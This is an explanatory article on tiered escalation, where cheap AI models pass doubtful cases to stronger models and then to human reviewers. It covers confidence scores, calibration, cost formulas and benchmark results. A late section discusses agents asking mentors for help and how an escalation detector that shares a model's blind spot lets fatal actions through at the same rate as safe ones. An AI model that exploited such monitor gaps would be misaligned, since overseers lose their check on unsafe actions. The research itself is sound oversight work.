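# Tiered escalation from cheap AI models to stronger models and then to people

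## How a case moves from a cheap model to a stronger one to a person

In tiered escalation, an inexpensive AI model handles every case first. A stronger, costlier model takes the cases in which the first answer looks doubtful, and a person takes those that still look doubtful after that. The cases may be customers' questions, students' essays, medical scans or a programming assistant's actions. Each level is called a *tier*, and passing a case to the next, costlier tier is called *escalation*.

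The method is older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier systems for finding objects in images, in which fast classifiers discarded cases without the object and left the rest to slower ones. In educational testing, the essay-scoring program e-rater sent disputed essays to a second human rater, according to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026).

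### One query, three tiers

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the full path a query can take from a small model to a large one to a human expert. The query might be, for example, a multiple-choice question from a medical exam, one of the kinds they tested.

The small model writes an answer. The system now needs an estimate of whether that answer is right, so it puts a follow-up question to a model: is this answer correct, yes or no? A language model produces text by giving each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. The software reads off the probabilities of YES and NO and computes

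p = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

With 0.60 on YES and 0.20 on NO, p is 0.75. Either the small model or the large one can do this checking. Using the large one costs more, but much less than having it reason through the question and write its own answer.

Raw values of p often cluster too close to 1, so Fanconi and van der Schaar use 100 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts the raw value into the probability that the answer is right. For each new answer, the fit gives a corrected probability, which serves as the confidence score, and a measure of how uncertain that probability is.

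The system then checks the small model's uncertainty and confidence. If the uncertainty is too high, the system refuses to answer and sends the question straight to the expert. Such a refusal by a model tier is an *abstention*. If the uncertainty is acceptable and the confidence is high enough, the user gets the small model's answer. If the uncertainty is acceptable but the confidence is too low, the system drops that answer and the large model answers the question afresh. The system then tests the uncertainty of the large model's answer and sends the question to the expert if the answer fails. An *accepted case* is one that an AI tier settles and no person ever sees.

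*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) uses a single score with two cut-offs. For example, with cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.3, the system would return an answer scored 0.9, pass a question scored 0.6 to the stronger model, and abstain on a question scored 0.2 without trying the stronger model. Skipping the stronger model makes sense only because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions (*correlated errors*).

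Neither design gives much detail about what happens after the models abstain. Zellinger and colleagues leave abstained questions unanswered, while Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that the expert supplies the correct answer, which the system then uses to adjust its thresholds. The system gets this feedback only for questions on which the models abstained. It doesn't learn from wrong answers it accepted, because nobody has marked them wrong.

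Escalation also changes the mix of cases that people see. If five of 1,000 scans show a cancer, the *prevalence*, the share of cases that have the thing being looked for, is 0.5%. If an AI correctly clears 600 healthy scans before the radiologist starts, prevalence among the remaining 400 rises to 1.25%. Removing cases before people see the rest is called *pre-filtering*. Any cancer among the cleared scans would be an accepted error.

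### Cascades, routers and advisors

The path just described is called a *cascade*. A cheap model answers first, and the system calls a costlier one only if that answer looks doubtful. A *router* instead picks one model before any model has answered. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys both. One of its examples, RouteLLM, learns from people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers and estimates, from the query alone, how likely the strong model is to give a better answer than the weak one.

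A router runs only one model per query, but it has to judge difficulty from the question alone and can't detect a wrong answer. A cascade checks the cheap model's answer before deciding whether to escalate, but the operator pays for both models, run one after the other, on every escalated query. Many systems combine the two, and the literature uses the terms loosely. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026), for instance, is about a cascade in the sense used here, despite the word "routing" in its title.

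An agent is a model that acts in steps, for example by running commands or searching the web. An *advisor* is a model that the agent consults during a task while continuing to do the work itself. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes the commercial version, in which a cheaper model, the executor, runs the task from start to finish. When the executor meets a decision it cannot reasonably resolve, it consults a stronger model, the advisor, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The advisor calls no tools and writes nothing that the user sees.

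An advisor setup differs from a cascade in ways that matter for oversight. In a cascade, the stronger model takes over the case, but with an advisor the cheap model, called the executor, keeps it and may ask for help too late or never. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor controls only the timing of the request, and Anthropic's servers forward the full transcript to the advisor. The request doesn't have to depend on a confidence score or threshold. If the call fails, the executor continues without advice. Developers can cap the number of calls, and in the experiments in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the executor may consult the advisor at most four times per task. Anthropic considers the arrangement less suited to single questions, where there is nothing to plan.

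### Confidence scores and thresholds

A *confidence score* is a number attached to an answer, and it should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system escalates a case when the answer's score is below the *threshold*. The *escalation rate* is the share of cases that a tier passes on. If three out of ten answers score below 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 produces an escalation rate of 30%.

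Similar confidence thresholds can send very different shares of decisions to a stronger model, depending on which small model is used. Burleigh, who works at the online education platform Khan Academy, tested three small models on 2,100 decisions about whether a student's conversation with a chatbot showed understanding of a mathematical point. For each decision, the models also stated the probability that they were correct. A threshold of 0.77 sent 7% of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions to a larger model, while a threshold of 0.80 sent 47% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano's. GPT-5.4-nano was right about 88% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged only about 82%, so many correct decisions fell below the threshold.

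That mismatch is a failure of *calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

A well-calibrated confidence score may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that gave every answer a score of 0.88 and was right 88% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate its right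 answers from its wrong ones.

Burleigh's third small model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came close to this. It used only three distinct values, nearly all close to 100%, and its AUROC was 0.678, against 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.857 for Claude Haiku. Poor calibration is the easier defect to correct, since an operator with some labelled cases can move the threshold to compensate. The adjustment works only until there is a *distribution shift*, meaning a change in the incoming cases or the models after someone set the thresholds.

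Scores come from four main sources. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. A stated percentage is a number the model writes beside its answer, as in Burleigh's study. Agreement among repeated answers is the share that match when the system asks the same question several times, so four matching answers out of five give 0.8. A separate verifier is another model, or a small program trained for the purpose, that reads the question and grades the answer.

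Which of these works best is unsettled, and the choice depends partly on practical constraints. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's programming interface does not expose token probabilities and that OpenAI disables them for its reasoning models. Repeated answers multiply the cost of the cheap tier. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compares nine scores but leaves out repeated answers, confidence requested after the fact and model judges because they all need extra calls. Still, *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 existing methods, and 13 of them rely on agreement among answers.

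Recent evidence is more favorable to stated confidence. Moslem and Kelleher report experiments in which stated confidence tracked correctness poorly and trained verifiers did better, but Burleigh points out that the small models in that work were far weaker than current ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. In six of those 17 errors, every repeated answer agreed with the wrong one, so a threshold on agreement would have accepted all six. Stated confidence is sensitive to wording, and rephrasing the request in an equivalent way moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a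 threshold of 0.8.

### What a query costs

Every query pays for the cheap model, and only escalated queries pay for the rest. If a share *s* of all queries reaches the strong model and a share *h* reaches a person, the average cost is

cost per query = cheap call + *s* × strong call + *h* × human review.

In an example system, a call to the cheap model costs $0.001, a call to the strong model costs $0.03 and a human review costs $5. The strong model receives 30% of queries, and a person reviews 5% of all queries.

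| Tier | Share of queries | Price per case | Average cost per query | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 100% | $0.001 | $0.001 | 0.4% |
| Strong model | 30% | $0.03 | $0.009 | 3.5% |
| Person | 5% | $5 | $0.25 | 96% |
| Total | | | $0.26 | 100% |

The model prices are realistic for late 2026. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a query of 1,250 tokens with an answer of 500 costs $0.03. The same exchange costs about $0.0004 with GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI lists at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's *Pricing* shows a narrower gap, a factor of ten between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The $5 pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour.

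The total cost therefore depends mostly on how often cases reach a person. Halving the use of the strong model saves less than half a cent per query, while cutting human review from 5% of queries to 4% saves five cents, more than five times the total spent on the strong model. An operator could drop the cheap model and send every query to the strong one, which would add two cents per query but still save money overall if human review fell below 4.6%. The objection to repeated answers is also much weaker here, because nine extra cheap calls cost $0.009, which a reduction of 0.2 percentage points in human review would cover.

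Savings calculated for models alone can mislead for the same reason. Zellinger and colleagues give an example in which early abstention cuts the cost of running the models by 6.75% but raises the abstention rate from 30% to 31.5%. If each abstention led to a $5 review, the extra reviews would add $0.075 per query, more than twice the price of calling the strong model every time.

These figures depend on the price of a review. When 5% of cases reach a person, human review accounts for most of the total cost if each review costs more than $0.20. But Burleigh's human raters took a median of 4.1 seconds per decision, which costs about $0.06 at $50 an hour. With that price in the table, human review falls to 22% of the total, and the choice of models again has a large effect on cost.

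### What the evidence has to answer

How well such a system works depends on three things, one of which is whether it escalates the right cases. Burleigh tested this by comparing the small model's agreement with human raters on the decisions it kept and on those it escalated. The measure was Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Haiku's kappa was 0.83 on the decisions it kept and 0.21 on those it escalated, so the score did separate the hard cases from the easy ones.

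Another question is whether the next tier does better on the escalated cases. Bouchard points out that escalation raises accuracy only where the current model is wrong and the later answer is right. Such an escalation is a *rescue*, and one that replaces a right answer with a wrong one is a *harm*. If a stronger model rescues 30 of 100 escalated cases and harms eight, the net gain is 22 correct answers, whatever the model's overall accuracy. In Burleigh's data, the larger Claude model raised kappa on the escalated decisions from 0.21 to 0.47, a real improvement that still leaves a good deal for a person to correct. The theory of thresholds covers whether the gain justifies the price.

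An operator also needs to know how many wrong answers the system accepts without human review. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this error rate depends on the denominator. If one tier accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong, its accepted errors are 2% of all queries but 20% of the answers it accepted. The first figure is convenient for a designer because the tiers' figures add up to the total for the system, but the second matters to anyone who received one of those answers. Reviewers normally see only the cases that the models escalate, so to measure either rate, an operator has to pay people to check a sample of accepted cases.

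## Theory: when escalating a case is worth its cost

The decision to send a case to a person compares two expected losses. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p and a wrong answer costs L dollars. Accepting the answer then loses (1 − p)L on average. A review costs c dollars, and the reviewer gets cases of this kind right with probability h, so review loses c + (1 − h)L on average. Review is the cheaper choice when

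c + (1 − h)L < (1 − p)L.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold. Escalate when

p < h − c/L.

If a review costs $5, an error costs $100 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.95 − 5/100 = 0.90. It drops to 0.70 if an error costs only $20, or if errors still cost $100 but the reviewer is right only 75% of the time.

| Cost of an error | Threshold if the reviewer is right 95% of the time | Threshold if the reviewer is right 75% of the time |
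|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.945 | 0.745 |
| $100 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| $20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| $5 | never review | never review |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for software that reads fields from financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for all fields. If h − c/L is zero or less, even an answer that is certainly wrong isn't worth reviewing. For example, if a review costs $5 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, review isn't worthwhile for any answer when an error costs less than about $5.26.

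### What goes into the formula

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests that an error costs about $1 in one use and more than $100 in another. When an error costs $1, a $5 review is never worth it. In a content moderation experiment, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a mistake. Even with a perfect reviewer, the confidence threshold should then be only 0.36, so the system should accept some answers that are more likely wrong than right. An operator who used the 0.90 threshold from the first example here would pay for many reviews that cost more than they save.

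The cost of review includes waiting. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* prices delay separately, at perhaps $1 a minute where speed matters little. At that price, a ten-minute wait for a reviewer raises c from $5 to $15 and lowers the threshold for $100 errors from 0.90 to 0.80. A long queue is therefore a reason to escalate less, at least until the operator hires more reviewers.

The two possible mistakes often have different costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that the threshold then depends on which answer the model gave. Suppose a missed fault costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $50, and a reviewer who is always right charges $5. The system should accept "no fault" without review only if its confidence is at least 99.5%, but it can accept "fault" at 90%.

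The reviewer's accuracy, h, is the easiest input to get wrong because it refers only to the cases that the models escalate, which are harder than average. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of all cases but on 75% of the escalated ones, where the model is right on 60%. Review gains 15 percentage points on those cases, but an operator who used the overall figure would expect 35. If the reviewer does worse than the model on the escalated cases, which can happen when they are too hard for the reviewer, the operator pays for review that adds errors. Measuring h requires escalated cases with known answers, which an operator can slip into the reviewers' ordinary queue.

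Errors in p cost money too. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) assumes a perfect reviewer, which makes the threshold 1 − c/L, and proves that any other threshold costs more. It also covers models whose stated confidence is off by a constant amount. Suppose the true probabilities of being right are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the correct threshold is 0.90 and an error costs $100. If a model overstates its confidence by 0.05, answers with a true probability between 0.85 and 0.90 are wrongly accepted. These are 10% of all cases, and accepting them costs an average of $2.50 more per case than escalating them, or $0.25 per query. Doubling the overstatement to 0.10 quadruples the loss to $1 per query, because it doubles both the number of wrongly accepted cases and the average loss on each.

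### Chow's reject rule

The formula extends a much older result. In 1957, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for rejecting doubtful cases. He analyzed it further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the rule in its usual form. The classifier computes the probability of each class and rejects the case if the highest probability is below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection. Rejected cases typically went to manual classification, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000).

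Chow's rule is the special case in which h is 1 or, equivalently, a rejection carries a fixed penalty whatever happens next. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error, so the classifier answers when its confidence is above 0.8. A confidence of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, so the score only has to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold.

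Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how often such a system can reject cases. The model's answer to every rejected case has more than a 1 − t chance of being wrong, where t is the threshold. A well-calibrated model that errs on 4% of cases can therefore reject at most 40% of them at a threshold of 0.90, because more rejections would imply more errors than the model makes. An operator who sees a higher escalation rate can infer that the model's confidence scores are too low.

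Chow found that if the model's probabilities are exactly right, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 rejects another 3% of cases, about 9% of those cases must be wrong. Adding up all such slices above the threshold gives the errors among accepted cases, which nobody reviews. The calculation itself needs no labelled cases, but an operator can't establish that the probabilities are exactly right without labels.

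Fumera and colleagues show that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors. If a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too many cases of the first and rejects too many of the second. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested it on 10,944 pixels from images of English farmland, sorted into five classes such as potatoes and bare soil. At rejection rates up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. But this experiment is weaker support for the method than the theoretical argument, because they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy. On those data, the best five thresholds could hardly do worse than the best single one, since all five can be set to the same value.

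*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that raising the threshold never lowers the escalation rate, but can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers unless confidence tracks correctness. If a model's most confident answers include its worst mistakes, a stricter threshold removes good answers and keeps those mistakes. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and considers a system badly built if its operator can't change the threshold when the stakes change.

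### Adding a strong model before the person

A strong model placed between the cheap model and the human reviewer needs to settle only a small share of cases to pay for itself. If a call costs $0.03 and a human review costs $5, the strong model breaks even when it settles 0.6% of the cases that would otherwise reach a person, or one in 167. DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate of the models tested on a set of mathematics problems, cost about $0.0014 per question at the prices Bouchard used in May 2026, so it would need to settle only about one case in 3,600.

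This calculation leaves out mistakes. Each case that the strong model settles saves the $5 review, but extra errors can cancel that saving. If an error costs $100, they do so once the model is wrong on those cases 5 percentage points more often than a person would be. The margin is 25 points if an error costs $20, and half a point if it costs $1,000.

Suppose the strong model settles 40% of the cases it receives and errs on them 2 points more often than a person. If each error costs $100, each settled case saves $5 but adds $2 in expected error costs. After subtracting $0.03 for the call, the average gain per case received is 0.4 × $3 − $0.03 = $1.17. If the gap is 6 points instead, the operator loses $0.43 per case. The price of the call hardly affects either result, and whether the middle tier makes or loses money depends on the size of the gap.

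Settled answers can also be accurate enough on average and still include some that should be escalated. If a person would be right 95% of the time, the break-even gap of 5 points means that the strong model's settled answers must be right at least 90% of the time, the same threshold as in the first example. A batch could meet that average and still contain a group that is right only 70% of the time. Errors in that group cost an average of $30 per answer, while escalating would cost $10 per answer, including the review and the reviewer's own errors, so the operator would do better to escalate the whole group.

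The same calculation applies to an advisor, but it uses the error rate of the finished work, because the cheap model may misapply good advice.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

The formula also applies to the step from the cheap model to the strong one. Here c is the price of a call and h is the strong model's accuracy on the case. At $0.03 a call and $100 an error, c/L is 0.0003, so almost any improvement in the chance of a right answer justifies the call. The decision therefore depends on whether the strong model is more likely to be right on this case, which the cheap model's confidence does not directly measure.

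Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule for two models is to escalate a case when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. For example, the first model might have a 60% chance of being right on case A and the second 65%, while on case B their chances are 75% and 95%. A threshold on the first model's confidence would escalate A before B, although escalation would gain only 5 points on A and 20 on B.

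Their analysis also shows that the first model's confidence is enough if and only if it ranks cases in the same order as the difference in reliability between the two models does. This holds, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on every case, because the difference then depends only on the first model. A second model that is always right is equally reliable on every case, which is why Chow's rule needs only one score.

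Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which confidence does worse than the best rule, and reproduced each of them with image classifiers:

- The second model is a specialist. They paired a general classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog pictures in a standard image collection but on only 4% or 2% of the others. The confidence rule sent the specialist pictures of other things, on which it did poorly.
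- Some labels are random. They scrambled the training labels of 10 or 25 classes out of 100. The first model was rightly unsure about those pictures, but the second could do no better than chance, so escalating them wasted calls.
- The mix of cases changes. They trained both models on many examples of some classes and few of others, then tested them on equal numbers. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the first model's confidence didn't reflect this.

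To fix this, they trained a small network to predict how much better the second model would do, using only the first model's output probabilities. In all three situations, this learned rule was more accurate than a confidence threshold over a wide range of escalation rates. It gained little or nothing when both models were generalists trained on clean labels. It could also overfit. With a specialist trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, one version did well on its training data but not on new pictures. If the first model's output contains no information about the second model's mistakes, the learned rule ends up close to the confidence rule.

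Human reviewers are specialists too. A reviewer may judge refund requests well and database commands badly, in which case using a single h for all escalated cases misstates the value of reviewing either kind.

### Ranking cases by rescue minus harm

The difference between the two models' chances of being right comes down to rescues and harms. The chance that both are right counts equally toward each model and cancels out, which leaves

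gain from escalating = probability of rescue − probability of harm.

*Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system with a fixed number of strong-model calls should use them on the cases where this gain is largest. The system's expected accuracy is the small model's accuracy plus the average gain per case, which is the total gain on the escalated cases divided by the number of all cases. Suppose a plan escalates a case with an expected gain of 0.05 and leaves one with an expected gain of 0.20 to the small model. Swapping the two uses the same number of calls and adds 0.15 expected right answers. Such swaps never lower the total, and they end when the escalated cases are the ones with the largest gains.

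The proof assumes that every call costs the same and that the system has the true probabilities, given the information available after the small model has answered. It assumes nothing about how good the models are. Ranking cases by the chance that the small model is wrong gives the same order only under restrictive conditions, such as when the large model corrects every error and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. When both models fail on the same questions, that ranking uses calls on errors that the large model can't correct.

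To apply the result, Wang and colleagues trained two small networks, one to predict rescues and the other harms. The networks' inputs were mainly the probabilities the small model gave to the four answer letters, along with the question's length and source benchmark. The team ran the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 5,165 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. They trained the networks on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

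On the test half, the small model was right 61.8% of the time and the large one 68.9%. Rescues made up 12.4% of the questions and harms 5.3%, and the difference of 7.1 points is exactly the gap between the models. The methods differed in which questions they escalated:

| How the system chose what to escalate | Accuracy with 25% escalated | Accuracy with 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 65.4% |
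| Lowest confidence | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Highest predicted chance that the small model is wrong | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Highest predicted chance of rescue | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| Rescue minus harm | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Escalating the best half of the questions gave 69.4%, slightly more than the 68.9% from escalating all of them, because escalating the other half would have caused more harms than rescues. The margin is about 13 questions out of some 2,580, which could well be chance. The lead of 2.3 points over the confidence rule is more substantial. The lead over the error predictor was 1.3 points in the main test, and between 0.5 and 1.1 points when Wang and colleagues left one benchmark out of the training and tested on it.

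Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with these counts. It reports that when a quarter of the questions went to the large model, 69% of those calls were rescues. That would make rescues 17% of all questions, but the counts give only 12.4%. The paper also reports 71.1% accuracy for a perfect ranking at the same escalation rate, but such a ranking would already have escalated every rescue and reached 74.2%. The proof doesn't depend on these figures, but the measured advantage needs replication.

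The best result also did not save computing time. The small model took 12.8 milliseconds per question and the large one 19.6, so a cascade that escalated half of the questions averaged 22.6. Sending everything straight to the large model would have been faster but half a point less accurate. A cascade saves time here only if it escalates less than about 35% of the questions. With commercial models whose prices differ by a factor of ten or more, a cascade can escalate a much larger share and still save money. Both models also came from one family, and multiple-choice questions make it unusually easy to tell whether escalation rescued or harmed an answer.

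### What guarantees for cautious agents assume

The analysis so far treats an error as a financial loss that savings elsewhere can offset. Some errors are irreversible, and researchers have separately studied whether an agent can avoid them by consulting a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that chooses the next action on request. The aim is for the agent to stay about as safe as its mentor while asking for help less often over time.

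*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps many possible models of the world and weights them by how well they fit its experience. It considers the most probable models, for example enough to cover 95% of the total weight, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It tends to ask a mentor when the mentor's way of acting looks likely to do clearly better than that plan, and always asks when every plan might end in the worst possible outcome. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its rate of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad.

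These proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities the agent considers. The agent is an idealization that no computer could run in a complex world, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. The safety result also doesn't rule out the mentor causing the catastrophe, so Cohen and Hutter have to add that people trust the mentor not to cause it.

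*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first proves that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a high rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. The proof uses a world with many separate regions, where an answer about one region reveals nothing about the next. An agent that asks rarely has to guess in most regions, and the small risks of its guesses add up over time.

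The result becomes positive if the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy and asks for help when a situation is too different from those it has asked about. Over time, both the rate of asking and the total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

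That can take a very long time. Without constants and logarithms, their bound on the rate of asking after a million decisions is 10% if one number describes each situation and 72% if ten numbers do. This is a worst case, and a real agent might ask much less, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, so their guarantee can still hold when the mentor is a fallible AI. But it promises only that the agent will become almost as safe as its mentor, so using a fallible one removes the reason for wanting the guarantee. They write that high-stakes uses need a mentor that is almost always safe, and that an application without one is perhaps better avoided. Even a mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, and an agent that matches it perfectly does no better. The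 guarantee also assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, which is doubtful for a commercial model because its developer may update or withdraw it.

In both proofs, the mentor chooses the action. Many deployed systems instead ask a reviewer to approve an action the agent proposes, which is a different task. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never stumble into a disaster may still fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to one.

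Escalation can also fail when the agent and its checker have the same blind spot. Qian studies a specialist model with a detector that decides, for each task, whether to act or escalate. If the detector receives only a simplified version of the task, in which certain safe tasks and certain fatal ones look identical, it must let both through at the same rate, whatever its threshold. A detector that lets through 90% of the safe tasks in such a group also lets through 90% of the fatal ones. The proof covers only detectors that lack the information needed to tell the tasks apart. Two models with similar training may have that information and misinterpret it in the same way, which would have much the same effect. Qian proposes giving the detector information that the specialist lacks and limiting the damage any single action can do, for example with a cap on spending.

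## Benchmark tests of cascades between language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To test a cascade, researchers usually run every model on every question, record the answers, confidence scores and costs, and then calculate what the cascade would have returned at each possible confidence threshold. They can use one set of records to compare thousands of cascades on the same questions.

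These tests simplify the task a good deal. No people take part, so the tests can't show how accurate reviewers are on escalated cases or what confidence level should trigger human review. The questions are fixed, so their distribution doesn't shift between setting the thresholds and testing them. Every wrong answer counts the same, whereas the threshold formula depends on how serious each error is. Most tests also use single questions rather than agents working over many steps.

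### What the first systems saved

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known cascade of commercial language models. A small text model trained for the task reads each question and answer and scores the answer from 0 to 1. For a given budget, an optimizer chooses three of 12 commercial models, the order in which to call them and the score thresholds for accepting an answer.

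One test used 10,000 financial headlines, and the models had to tell from each one which way the price of gold was going. The optimizer put the small model GPT-J first and accepted its answers if they scored above 0.96. Next came J1-Large, another small model, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than sending every headline to GPT-4 and was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right.

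Chen and colleagues also claimed savings of up to 98% with no loss of accuracy. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the 98% and 80% figures come from different budget settings and don't conflict. Both figures use the best single model as the baseline and date from a time when prices differed by a factor of up to 100.

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained the router mentioned earlier mainly on 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. They added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The router sends a query to the strong model if that model's estimated chance of giving the better answer is high enough. With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one, they reported cutting costs by more than half with little loss of quality. In one example, the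 router recovered half of the quality gap between the two models by sending 37% of queries to GPT-4, while random selection would have required sending 50%.

### Scoring a long answer

A long answer has a probability for every token, and the system has to reduce these to one confidence score. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of doing this using FLAN-T5, a long-outdated family of Google models.

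Multiplying the token probabilities gives long answers low scores regardless of their quality. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of ten tokens scores 0.60 and an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.006. Averaging the probabilities overcorrects, because models tend to be least certain about the first few tokens of an answer. Short answers therefore get low averages, and the system escalates too many of them. Either method can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters, such as a name in an otherwise predictable sentence.

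Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at individual quantiles of the token probabilities. The lowest probability picked out translations that repeated themselves or contained unreadable characters. No single quantile worked best on every dataset, so they trained a small network to combine several. They compared methods by accuracy averaged over all escalation rates. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, multiplying the probabilities did 13% worse than escalating at random, while the trained network did 15% better.

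With newer models, the best choice of score still depends on the task. Among the simple token scores Bouchard compared in 2026, the lowest token probability did best on TriviaQA, but an average over all tokens did best on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions.

### Calibrating the score before setting a threshold

Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested a cascade from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 12-billion-parameter model on 75,000 labelled queries from a company's photo search. The models had to turn each query into fields such as camera, lens and shutter speed. The raw score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position, averaged over the answer.

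Kotte used 22,500 queries to fit a curve that converts this score into the probability of an error, another 15,000 to choose the threshold, and the rest for testing. The average gap between predicted and actual error rates fell from 0.12 to 0.03. The small model scored 0.847 and the large one 0.932 on F1, which penalizes both missed and spurious fields. The cascade scored 0.91, with a reported saving of 31% over using the large model for everything.

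That saving is too high, because Kotte's formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has already answered it. The large model cost 3.02 times as much as the small one, and the reported costs imply that the cascade escalated about 53% of queries. Adding the missing small-model calls reduces the saving to about 13%. The same correction cuts the saving from the simplest alternative, a threshold on the uncorrected entropy (spread) of the token probabilities, from 24% to 2%. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, the correction would reduce the first cascade's saving only from 42% to 37%.

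Kotte concludes that calibration is the part of the system most worth engineering. But the fitted curve never decreases, so it can't change the order of the cases. A threshold on the raw score could escalate any group of cases that a threshold on the calibrated score would. The advantage over entropy must therefore come from the raw score or from where the thresholds were set. Calibration is still useful because it gives the operator a probability to use in the threshold formula.

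The photo queries also suited a confidence threshold unusually well. The first model's confidence is enough to decide which queries to escalate when the second model is equally reliable on every query. This workload came close to that condition, since the large model scored 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries.

### Does the score measure more than difficulty?

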